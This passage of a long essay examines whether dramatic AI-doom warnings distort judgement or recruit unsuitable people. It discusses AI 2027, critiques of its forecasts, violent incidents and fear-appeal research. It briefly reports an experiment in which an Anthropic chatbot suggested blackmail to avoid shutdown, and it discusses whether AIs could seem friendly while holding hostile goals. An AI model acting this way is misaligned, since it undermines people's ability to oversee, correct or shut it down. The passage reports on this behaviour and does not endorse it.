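Readers of the darker ending may be even more surprised that Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, because he thinks keeping them alive would take so few of its resources. A vivid scene can't easily convey such doubt. Valentine argued, in replies under his own post, that most people treat a 10% chance of disaster as either nothing or a certainty, so publicising a frightening possibility makes them expect it.

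Critics also attacked the forecasting model behind the date. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admits to "a few outright errors", but argues that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone, and that armies rehearse wars even though nobody can predict their course. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* recommends reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to win readers over to a millenarian outlook. Someone who reads it both ways may struggle to tell whether the forecast or the fiction persuaded them.

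Tversky and Kahneman's results also suggest a partial remedy. In a problem about heart attacks, 65% of people committed the fallacy when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many people out of 100 fitted each description. A reader of *AI 2027* could estimate how many of 100 possible futures include all of its main events, and then how many of the 100 include human extinction by any route.

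### Decisions under threat and in a hurry

Giora Keinan's 1987 experiment is the standard evidence that people under threat consider fewer options. Keinan gave 101 students multiple-choice problems on a computer and led some of them to expect electric shocks. The threatened students more often answered before looking at all the alternatives, and looked through them less systematically. They had no time limit, so the threat itself seems to have narrowed their search.

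Hurry can also narrow what people notice about others. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to give a short talk in another building. On the way, each student passed a man slumped and groaning in a doorway. He got help from 63% of the students who thought they had time to spare and 10% of those who thought they were late. Some were going to speak about the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference to whether they helped.

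Valentine claims to have seen something like this around AI risk. He describes people deceiving others about what their projects were for, reasoning that the ends justified the means, and dismissing outsiders as "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. He thinks terrified people easily lose track of morality. He doesn't name cases, and ambitious people in many calm professions also deceive and belittle others, so it is hard to tell how much of this behavior came from fear.

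Experiments that last minutes also exaggerate the problem for people who have months and can show their drafts to colleagues. But sometimes these people are in a hurry too. Lifland and colleagues said they wanted their November forecast out quickly because the subject was so urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. If they are right about 2027, a polished version six months later would have been much less useful. Publishing early and inviting corrections seems a reasonable compromise, but it works only if the authors make the corrections.

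### Opponents as enemies

A dramatic story usually needs a villain. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argues that activists make catastrophe more likely by encouraging groups to see one another as enemies, because groups that expect to have to destroy each other stop looking for a deal. Its public example is a post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the heads of AI companies would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. The essay objects to broadcasting even sincere claims of hatred, since someone who believes that two leaders hate each other can mention it privately to a friend instead of announcing it to both leaders' followers.

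Research from the last years of the Cold War gives this some support. Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked Americans about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to Ronald Reagan, 90% thought it even-handed or favourable to the United States. When they attributed the same plan to Mikhail Gorbachev, 44% did. That gap is a concern for anyone hoping for a treaty on AI, since the other side will have to propose some of the terms. However, the study only shows the effect of enmity that people already feel, so it doesn't show whether a few angry posts can create it.

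*AI 2027* may have had this effect unintentionally. According to *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, readers broadly take the scenario as a warning about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. The essay cites an interview in which JD Vance, the US vice president, indicated that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether, given the arms race he had described, the government could pause if AI were getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know. S.K., a commenter on LessWrong, defends the scenario by pointing out that one of its footnotes denies any attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. But a footnote is unlikely to change what a politician takes from a story in which China steals the decisive technology.

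Commenters on the enmity essay raised serious objections. They argued that warning someone whom the other side already treats as an enemy may protect them, and that policymakers who plan for cooperation between AI companies need to know whether their heads can stand each other. They also said that people who value the truth don't like to keep quiet about it to protect the mood. One commenter compared people who insist on building superhuman AI to a mad scientist experimenting on people without their consent, and wrote that they "absolutely are enemies" if they won't stop.

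Another commenter suggested condemning what the builders do without calling them evil and beyond persuasion. Engineers may change jobs after hearing an argument about their work, but they are unlikely to listen to someone who has already dismissed them as people. Critics who take this approach can still demand that the builders stop.

### Doom talk as unrelated pain

Valentine's most contentious claim is that talk of doom may express pain unrelated to AI. His parents grew up with predictions of unbreathable air and a population collapse, and later watched others panic about the millennium computer bug and the Mayan calendar. His father thought such people were projecting their fear of death onto the world. Valentine suggests that some very clever people may carry distress from infancy, before they had words for it, and express it by describing the world as horrifying. When they gather and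 agree how terrible everything is, each feels heard but not comforted, so they describe something still worse. He says he isn't sure this is happening, and he accepts that the risk from AI is real.

He predicted that if he was right, the situation would always seem to be getting worse. A friend of his compared this to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually loops. He therefore asked people to stop and reconsider in January 2028 if things still felt much as they had in 2025. In the meantime, he supported the campaign and had pre-ordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

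Many readers found the psychology implausible, since it would require many accomplished researchers to share a hidden wound that distorted their thinking about this one subject. But even if the story were true of someone, it wouldn't refute what they believe. A person who fears fire because of a childhood accident may still be right that the kitchen is burning. The origin of a belief can, however, affect how far others should rely on it. If someone would have predicted doom whatever the evidence, or has a salary that depends on AI being safe, their confidence isn't evidence, and you have to examine the arguments yourself.

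Forecasts have also moved in both directions. An *AI 2027* co-author replied to Valentine that his expected date had moved about a year later, and that this had been "really nice, psychologically". By the time of Lifland's interview, Kokotajlo's median for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything had moved from 2028 to 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter forecasts still.

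The larger jump in November 2026 came after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress faster than before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about how hard the tests were. Kokotajlo responded to the new forecast with fear, sadness and anger. His feelings seem to have come after the evidence, though nobody can check whether he would have trusted a reassuring estimate as readily.

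None of this fully answers Valentine, who was complaining about tone more than dates, and people can sound just as desperate while they push their forecasts later. But a growing sense of danger can also come from correct reasoning, without any hidden pain. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives dangerous AI a 20% chance of arriving within two years, a 50% chance spread evenly over 2028 to 2032, and a 30% chance of arriving later or never. The chance that it arrives in the next five years is 50%. If it hasn't arrived by the start of 2028, the forecaster rules out the first possibility and scales up the others, and the chance for the next five years rises to 62.5%.

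The year 2028 is also too early to test most forecasts. One commenter wrote that people with fairly short timelines mostly thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and that judging the forecasts in 2028 would make no sense according to about 80% of registered predictions. Valentine replied that he hadn't known this, because almost everything he heard was about the next few years. This is some evidence for his broader worry, since even he, a member of the community since 2011, had mistaken the most dramatic forecasts for the typical ones.

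The date is now a better test of the *AI 2027* team's forecasts than it was. If AI companies still depend on human researchers in January 2028 without having deliberately slowed down, the team will have been wrong about something it called likely, and its dates will deserve less trust. But as another commenter noted, a delay in superhuman AI is hardly evidence about how dangerous it will be.

### Whether a story of doom can be wrong

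In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the harsher charge that no observation could count against the case for doom until it is too late. They run Mechanize, a start-up working to automate jobs, and open by noting that their critics expect this work to destroy the world. They therefore have an interest in the answer, as their opponents do.

Barnett and colleagues criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which they say replaces evidence with parables. One of its three parts is a story about an AI named Sable. The chapter arguing that AIs will acquire alien goals has about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but effectively no research on real systems. When critics point out that millions of people use AI every day without catching it plotting murder, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies trained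 these systems to seem friendly, so their friendliness is weak evidence. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would cast suspicion on a coworker who brings in home-made cookies, since the coworker might be plotting to poison the office. Without specific evidence of a plot, they say, you should assume that the coworker is being kind.

S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an unfortunate quirk that hurts how the arguments come across but doesn't make them less relevant, and says they fit into a few sentences. S.K. also answers the point about friendly AI, arguing that no current system could survive without people or take over the world, so one with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. Both sides therefore expect current systems to behave well.

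Suppose someone thinks the two views equally likely, and expects today's AIs to seem friendly with 90% probability if Yudkowsky and Soares are right and 99% probability if they are wrong. Seeing friendly AIs should then lower that person's confidence in doom from 50% to about 48%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an observation can count against a theory while barely changing its probability. For the same reason, friendly chatbots only weakly support the optimists' view.

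Barnett and colleagues make a stronger argument when they ask for predictions made in advance. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easy it would be to make today's language models behave in a friendly way, and then claimed that this had always fitted their theory. A theory that can be made to fit any result deserves less credit than one that made a prediction that could have failed, even if nobody has refuted it. But their demand can go too far. One reply on the EA Forum objected to their insistence on empirical evidence alone. There can't be direct evidence beforehand for a theory about what happens when AI first becomes able to defeat humanity. Barnett and colleagues concede this, and ask only that the theory also predict something about earlier systems.

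*AI 2027* does better by this standard because it gives dates and numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. By August 2026 the team's range was 70–90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also lists misses. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but this had apparently not happened, and a survey used to measure public attention to AI had shown no increase. In November the team calculated from METR's estimate that the speedup of research by AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

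So the most vivid of these stories is also one of the easiest to check, which shows that a dramatic claim can be falsifiable. But the parts that can be checked so far concern the speed of progress and the behaviour of companies and governments. Accurate predictions about those give the authors some credibility as forecasters, but they are only indirect evidence for the part of the story in which everyone dies.

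### When calm misleads

Calm can also distort judgement, which people who distrust alarm sometimes overlook. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When students sat with two people secretly working for the researchers, who noticed the smoke but kept writing, only 10% reported it. The rest stayed in the smoke because they took the others' composure as evidence that nothing was wrong, and many later explained the smoke away as steam or air-conditioning vapour.

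Yudkowsky relied on the smoke experiment in a 2017 essay, arguing that no event will ever make it socially safe for everyone to worry about advanced AI at once. If he is right, a few people willing to look alarmed may help others judge the risk correctly. The students in the smoke had a false sense of safety, and a calmer tone would have strengthened it.

Warnings about doom talk can be alarming too. Valentine thinks fear has damaged people's minds and morals, that letting it guide them may bring about the disaster they dread, and that their emotional state is "a much more urgent problem demanding attention first". His warning combines grave danger, urgency and a call to drop other work, much like the talk about AI that he objects to. In an earlier post he compared fear of AI to an addiction and urged readers to get sober. Some recognised themselves and were grateful. One reader who largely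 agreed with him, and who already limited their time on existential risk, felt so awful and helpless while skimming the post that they decided not to read the rest.

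## The argument that drama attracts the wrong people

A dramatic warning could harm the field by affecting who comes to work in it, even if it doesn't harm any reader's nerves or judgement. An advert for someone to test whether AI systems hide what they can do will attract different people from an advert for the same post which says that everyone on Earth may die unless the reader steps forward. Some of the people who answer the second advert may do more harm than good.

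Drama can change how many people pay attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a video by Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety. The video covered an experiment in which a chatbot made by Anthropic suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Hardly anyone watched it until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper. It then reached 10 million views. The new title also made a different claim, so the framing wasn't all that changed. We can't tell from the view count what sort of people the new viewers were, and the selection argument depends on that.

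### Who the wrong people are

Some critics worry that drama attracts status seekers. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng lists attention and the chance to "play savior" among the rewards for frightening people about AI. He has seen people make mild statements, receive praise for them and grow more alarmist over time. These people were already involved, but anyone who wants such rewards, or wants to feel that they know something outsiders don't, also has a reason to join. Valentine similarly writes in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that people in the community seem "excited and transfixed by the horror". He recalls that conversations at rationalist parties in the 2010s often drifted to scenarios such as infinite torture.

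Ng concedes that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, and he says he strongly supports open-source AI, which safety laws might restrict. A vain researcher can also do excellent work. Vanity does harm mainly when the useful task is dull, such as checking someone else's data, and the exciting task is useless.

People who want to build the dangerous technology themselves are a more serious worry. An ambitious engineer who hears a warning that some machine could decide the fate of the world may also conclude that the machine would be the most important thing anyone ever made.

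People in fragile health are "wrong" only because an alarming environment may hurt them. Someone with severe anxiety might do very good research in a calm office but break down in a group that talks about extinction over lunch. People ready to use violence are presumably the rarest, but one of them could kill somebody and discredit everyone who shares the concern.

Suitability also depends on the job. Jeffrey Ladish, who argued for "playing to your outs", left Anthropic in 2022 and later founded the nonprofit Palisade Research. The Inquirer reports that he came to think there was plenty of research on how AI can evade human control, and that the field now needed people to explain it to the public. Someone who loves an audience may be ideal for that job even if they would be useless as a researcher.

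### Counting the suited and the unsuited

Suppose a sober call for recruits brings 10 applicants, 8 of them suited to the work, and a dramatic call brings 100, 40 of them suited. The dramatic call brings five times as many suited people, even though the share of applicants who are suited falls from 80% to 40%. So the lower share is not, by itself, a good reason to prefer the sober call.

The dramatic call adds 32 suited people and 58 unsuited ones compared with the sober call. If each suited person does one unit of good and each unsuited person does *h* units of harm, the dramatic call is better when *h* is less than about 0.55 (32/58). It is therefore probably better if unsuited people only waste some of their colleagues' time, but much worse if each one typically undoes a whole suited person's work.

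Screening changes the answer. Suppose an interview passes 90% of suited applicants and 20% of unsuited ones. The dramatic call then adds an average of 28.8 suited people and 11.6 unsuited ones, so it is the better choice unless an unsuited entrant does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a suited one does good. This break-even point rises in proportion to the ratio of the suited pass rate to the unsuited pass rate.

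| Screening | Sober call: suited / unsuited | Dramatic call: suited / unsuited | Break-even harm per unsuited entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 / 2 | 40 / 60 | 0.55 |
| Weak (passes 90% of suited, 60% of unsuited) | 7.2 / 1.2 | 36 / 36 | 0.83 |
| Good (passes 90% of suited, 20% of unsuited) | 7.2 / 0.4 | 36 / 12 | 2.5 |

This assumes that the organisation has room for everyone who passes. If it has eight openings and picks at random among those who pass the good interview, the dramatic call fills them with six suited people and two unsuited ones, while the sober call brings in nearly all suited people. A large pool helps a small organisation only if the organisation can tell the best applicants from the merely adequate. The dramatic call also requires 100 interviews instead of 10. Valentine remembers a similar problem from around 2011, when MIRI was so busy with summer programmes for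 newcomers that it got little research done, which annoyed some of its large donors.

The average harm from unsuited people can also come from a rare disaster. If 999 in 1,000 do no harm, and the other does enough to cancel the good done by 1,000 suited people, the average harm is one unit each. The dramatic call is the worse choice without screening. With the good interview it is the better choice, but only if the interview catches the dangerous person as reliably as it catches other unsuited people.

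But interviews can only screen out people who apply. A billionaire who reads a warning and starts an AI company doesn't need a job at a safety nonprofit, and neither does a stranger who decides to act alone. Screening is therefore least likely to catch the most harmful people on the critics' list.

### Warnings and the founding of AI companies

In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that people who feared advanced AI did more than anyone else to start the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task.

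Much of the case concerns DeepMind, which is now Google's main AI laboratory. In 2006 Yudkowsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel co-founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the promise and dangers of AGI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before they co-founded DeepMind. According to Torres, Hassabis went to Thiel's house after the conference to ask for money, and Thiel offered $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whom Yudkowsky's blog posts had convinced of the danger, invested in DeepMind the following year. A decade later he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic.

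The evidence about OpenAI is more direct, because it comes from one of the company's founders. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding, and "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Valentine makes a related claim about the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that grew out of MIRI to teach reasoning. He thinks CFAR's main contribution to the field was arguably its "key role in inspiring Elon Musk to create OpenAI", which he counts as an example of people helping to cause what they were trying to prevent.

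All of these witnesses have motives that could bias their accounts. Altman was partly teasing a critic, as Torres admits, and he benefits if that critic shares the responsibility. Torres opposes rationalism and effective altruism and concludes that governments should stop listening to them. Valentine wants the community to change its strategy. Still, they agree despite their different aims that the warnings played a part, and Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI.

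It is much less clear that the drama of the warnings attracted the founders. In the early 2000s, Legg was already contributing to a mailing list Yudkowsky had set up, and the list's description included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity". MIRI had begun with the same purpose. So Yudkowsky's early audience also heard that superhuman AI would be wonderful, and that message could have attracted someone who wanted to build it.

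A sober account might have interested the founders too, since it would also have had to include the claim that AI could become enormously powerful. For about a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The Inquirer reports that this quieter campaign supplied talented people to universities, think tanks and government, and also to the AI companies.

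Torres's argument weakens as it goes on. Torres first says that DeepMind might not have started without the conference, "or at least not when it did", and ends by calling it plausible that there would be no race at all without the doomers. But computers were getting faster, neural networks were beginning to work, and large companies had plenty of commercial reasons to invest in them. The warnings probably led some laboratories to start earlier and affected who ran them. That could still have done great harm if it took away years in which people might have learned to make AI safe. It could also have been a benefit if the likely alternative was a race among people who had never thought about the danger. Whether it helped or harmed depends on what would have happened without the warnings, and no one has a good way to find that out.

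### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to an outer gate. No one was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), authorities allege that he travelled to San Francisco intending to kill Altman. They also allege that within an hour of the attack he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down.

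He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, and also faces federal charges. In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that prosecutors say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. His lawyer told reporters at the court hearing that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment.

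Writings attributed to him link the attack to warnings about AI. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report that court documents quote him on "our impending extinction". A Substack account in his name had also posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among the industry figures who blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers".

Lehane had good reason to be angry, since someone had just attacked his boss's home. But his company also has a political interest in the question. OpenAI, Meta and allies of President Trump back political action committees that accuse the "doomers" of obstructing American progress. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who has started his own committee, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. If voters associate safety campaigners with firebombs, these groups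 will find it easier to defeat the laws the campaigners want.

Safety groups have the opposite interest, and their best reply is that they ask for laws and treaties. In his "Death With Dignity" post, Yudkowsky had explicitly warned desperate people against abandoning their ethics. After the May hearing, Moreno-Gama's lawyer said her client had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" on AI (Associated Press, 2026). If so, he already knew of the peaceful remedy. But her job is to defend him, and the district attorney calls the same events a targeted attack.

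This reply clears the campaigners of having called for violence, but it doesn't fully answer the selection argument, which depends only on a message that reaches millions also reaching a few people who are dangerous or very ill. Campaigners who intend no harm still have to consider those readers.

To show that dramatic rhetoric caused the attack, however, one would have to show that the attacker had read it and that he wouldn't have acted after reading a calmer version of the same claim. Calm versions were easy to find. Altman himself signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, and in 2015 he had said that AI would "most likely sort of lead to the end of the world". Psychosis makes the cause even harder to establish, because delusions often take their subject from the news. Someone who fell ill in 2026 might fix on AI, but might have fixed on something else in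 another decade.

### The Zizians

Outsiders call the small group around Jack LaSota the "Zizians." LaSota, known as Ziz, once moved in rationalist circles in the San Francisco Bay Area. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) links the group to six deaths since 2022. One member died during an attack on a landlord in California, and the landlord was killed about two years later. The parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were shot dead in Pennsylvania. A border agent and a member of the group died in a shootout in Vermont in January 2025. By February 2026, seven members were in jail in three states awaiting trial.

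The cases have moved slowly. In June 2026 a Pennsylvania prosecutor charged Zajko, a member of the group, with killing her parents (Ramer, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*). She had earlier denied any role in their deaths. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering the border agent and could face the death penalty. In September the two sides in her case were still exchanging evidence (Keays 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). In November, Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that LaSota, whom the authorities call the group's leader, will represent herself in a federal gun case in Maryland.

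People who think the rationalist community attracts the unstable often point to this group, which does have a connection to the community. LaSota was drawn to a community concerned with the end of the world and later turned on it. The 2019 protest that first led to charges against her targeted CFAR.

But AI is only one of the group's apparent concerns, alongside veganism, animal rights and gender identity, according to WHYY. None of the dead worked for an AI company or a safety organisation. The charges and allegations concern a landlord, a member's parents and a traffic stop, and it is hard to see how any of those deaths would have affected the risk from AI. Even if every defendant were guilty, fear of extinction might have brought some of them together without being why anyone killed. Isolation, an intense leader or a quarrel over rent could have mattered more, and a trial might not settle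 which mattered most.

### Why these cases don't give a rate

To use the example with the 10 and the 100 applicants, a recruiter needs to know how often a dramatic message attracts someone dangerous and how often a sober one does. The recruiter can't get either rate from the attack in San Francisco or the Zizians.

Suppose that five million people have heard the argument that AI will kill everyone, and that it has caused exactly one of them to attack somebody. That gives an estimated rate of one in five million, but because it rests on a single event, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 200 million to about one in 900,000. The assumptions are also doubtful, since nobody knows how many people have really taken in the argument, and the one attack may have had another cause.

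Counting the Zizians as seven more cases would also be a mistake, because they knew one another. If one person's influence explains the whole group, they are closer to a single case. Some people in any audience of several million will commit a violent crime in a given year, so we can't tell whether drama adds to the number without comparing the rate with that of a similar audience for a calmer message.

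News coverage makes the problem worse. If one reader of a book sets fire to a famous executive's home and another writes to a senator, newspapers around the world will report only the fire. People who judge by the cases they remember will therefore overestimate how many readers are violent.

Even a rate of violence too small to measure might still matter, because one successful assassination could do more damage to the cause than hundreds of good recruits could repair. But nobody can calculate from these cases whether dramatic recruiting has been worth it.

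### The people fiction brought in

The field's most dramatic recruiting material may be *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel of more than 600,000 words that Yudkowsky published online from 2010 to 2015. In it, an eleven-year-old Harry investigates magic as a scientist would. The phrase "heroic responsibility" comes from the book. In LessWrong's surveys of its readers in the early 2010s, a fifth or more said they had found the site through the novel. Some people who now do alignment research first encountered the subject that way, often as teenagers.

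In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on existential risk, granted $28,000 to give copies of the novel to medallists at international mathematics competitions. The grant shows only that the fund expected the novel to appeal to talented people, but critics who say that drama attracts the wrong people are unlikely to mean mathematically gifted teenagers.

Valentine's memories of the same period support this. In 2011 many members were excited about becoming "Beisutsukai", an order of masterful reasoners from Yudkowsky's short fiction. He writes that people came to CFAR's first workshops partly out of fear of AI, but at least partly out of excitement and hope. CFAR failed to turn anyone into that kind of reasoner. Valentine says it knew how to gather impressive people but not how to create them, so the selection effect worked in the field's favour.

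These stories don't establish a rate either, since readers who gave up don't answer the forum's survey. The novel also doesn't show that stories of doom attract good researchers, because it is often funny, hardly mentions AI, and has a hero who enjoys thinking. It may have recruited people who like solving problems, while a video with "murder" in the title could attract a quite different audience.

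Even a successful recruit can be hard to classify. Tallinn gave tens of millions of dollars to the movements trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, but he also helped fund DeepMind and Anthropic. Someone filling in the table above would first have to decide whether he counts as suited or unsuited.

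## Experiments on fear messages in health and climate

An experiment on a fixed group of people can show how a dramatic message affects those who read it, but not whom it attracts. Researchers give one randomly chosen group a frightening message and another a milder one or none at all, then compare what the two groups think, intend or do. Health psychologists have run such experiments since the 1950s, on dangers from tooth decay to HIV, and climate researchers have recently run some very large ones. The results are good evidence of cause, but many of the experiments measure everyday habits such as flossing rather than sustained work on a large risk.

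### Danger control and fear control

Many of the health experiments bear on the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. As *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* explains it, someone who receives a frightening message first judges how bad the threat is (severity) and how likely it is to affect them (susceptibility). If the threat seems serious, they then judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

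When a message frightens people, those who think they can do something useful try to control the danger. A driver who has just watched a film about a fatal crash, for example, puts the phone away. People who think they can't do anything useful control their fear instead. The driver might decide that he, unlike other people, can text safely, which makes him feel better but leaves him in as much danger as before.

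A message that AI will kill everyone scores as high as possible on severity and, for anyone who believes it, on susceptibility. It scores low on efficacy, because nobody knows whether a treaty or alignment research will succeed, and most readers can't do much about either. Witte's model therefore predicts a lot of fear control. The people Yudkowsky criticised in "Death With Dignity" for assuming away bad news about AI may be an example. But the model also predicts that a researcher with the right skills and a promising idea will respond to the same warning by working on the problem.

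### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. To compare results for different behaviors, such as flossing and vaccination, reviewers usually convert each one to *d*. This is the difference between the average scores of people who saw the frightening message and people who didn't, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If *d* is 0.29, about 61% of the people who saw the message score above the average person who didn't, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

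Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) tested Witte's own model. Strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones did. They changed behaviour most when combined with high efficacy, and made people most defensive when combined with low efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín's *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022) converted some of these results to *d*. Statements that the recommended action works had an effect of 0.26 on behaviour across 12 studies, and statements that people could carry it out had an effect of 0.25 across 11.

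The largest review of fear messages is Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues' *Appealing to Fear* (2015), which covers 127 articles, 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The average effect across attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29 standard deviations. It was 0.43 when the message included a statement that people could take the recommended action or that the action would work, and 0.21 when it included neither. Tannenbaum and colleagues also looked for conditions under which fear appeals backfire and found none.

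That conclusion is about averages, and a campaigner can't count on getting the average result. In some experiments, frightening messages backfired badly. In a 1966 study of 52 smokers, the more frightening message made them less likely to go for screening, with an effect size of −1.57.

In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) set a much stricter standard, accepting only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did rather than what they thought or intended. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (effect size 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (0.71). Peters and colleagues concluded that nobody should use a threatening message unless pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy.

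Bigsby and Albarracín reviewed 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, leaving out attitudes as an outcome. The average effect was 0.31. They also examined the two kinds of efficacy separately. They found that fear appeals worked better when they stated that the action was effective, but no better when they told people they could carry it out.

| Review | Evidence | Effect of fear with efficacy | Effect of fear without it |
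|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies of behaviour | 0.31 | None detected |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples; attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons; intentions and behaviour | 0.35 (response efficacy only) | 0.18 |

The two larger reviews aren't independent. Albarracín worked on both, and the later one started from the earlier one's list of studies.

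### Why the reviewers disagree

Five years after their strict review, Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018) went further in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, calling the case for fear appeals simple and intuitive, but true only under "specific, rare circumstances". Much of their argument concerned the frightening pictures on cigarette packets. According to *Change of risk behaviour in young people*, they found the favourable studies of these pictures unconvincing because the studies hadn't accounted for smokers' confidence that they could quit (their self-efficacy). Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour*, says their case rests mainly on the claims that no convincing experiment shows that fear changes health behaviour without high self-efficacy, and that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting.

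*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists at least seven published replies to the article. Critics called it one-sided. Public bodies also disagree with each other. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

Both camps find that fear helps when people believe they can do something about the danger, with an effect of about 0.3 to 0.4. They disagree about what happens when people don't believe this, partly because they measure different outcomes. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, messages that stressed only how severe a danger was improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour could have been anywhere from −0.08 to 0.42.

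Other reviews also find that feelings change more easily than behaviour. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) found a strong correlation, 0.64, across experiments on drivers between seeing a threatening message and feeling afraid. Yet in Tannenbaum and colleagues' 27 samples on driving safety, the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was only 0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, only one of which measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, uptake was the same whether or not health workers' flipcharts about tetanus included frightening material.

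The camps also mean different things by low efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages that contained an efficacy statement with messages that didn't. But someone reading a tetanus warning probably already knows that a vaccine exists and is easy to get, even if the message doesn't say so. In one tetanus experiment in their data, the effect of fear was 0.59 without an efficacy message and 0.52 with one, so including the message didn't increase the effect.

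Encouragement can matter a great deal when people doubt themselves. Smalec and Klingle (2000) tested messages urging people to get help for bulimia. One version said that talking to someone would be easy, and the other said that it would probably be hard to admit the problem to a stranger. Fear had an effect of 1.40 with the encouraging version and −0.60 with the discouraging one. Each figure comes from only 22 people, so the true gap may be much smaller, but its direction matches Witte's model. A student wondering whether they could contribute anything to AI safety is probably more like these participants than like someone deciding whether to get a tetanus shot.

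Nobody has settled which kind of efficacy matters more. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one experiment that varied the two separately and measured intentions or behaviour, a 1987 study of exercise by Wurtele and Maddux. Fear had its largest effect (1.42) when there was no efficacy message, and it did not work (−0.11) when the message said only that the reader could manage the exercise. Neither camp's theory predicts this, but each comparison included only 40 women, so chance may explain much of it.

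If fear messages depend on response efficacy, they are harder to use honestly for AI than for most medical advice. A clinic can truthfully tell patients that a vaccine prevents tetanus, while an honest recruiter for alignment research can say only that the work might help. However, in the 17 comparisons where messages cast doubt on whether the recommended action would work, the average effect was still 0.23, no worse than for messages that didn't address the question. Admitting that a plan may fail may therefore do less harm than Witte's model implies. Telling people that they would find the action difficult seems riskier, since those messages had an average effect of only 0.09, and possibly none.

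### More fear, more often

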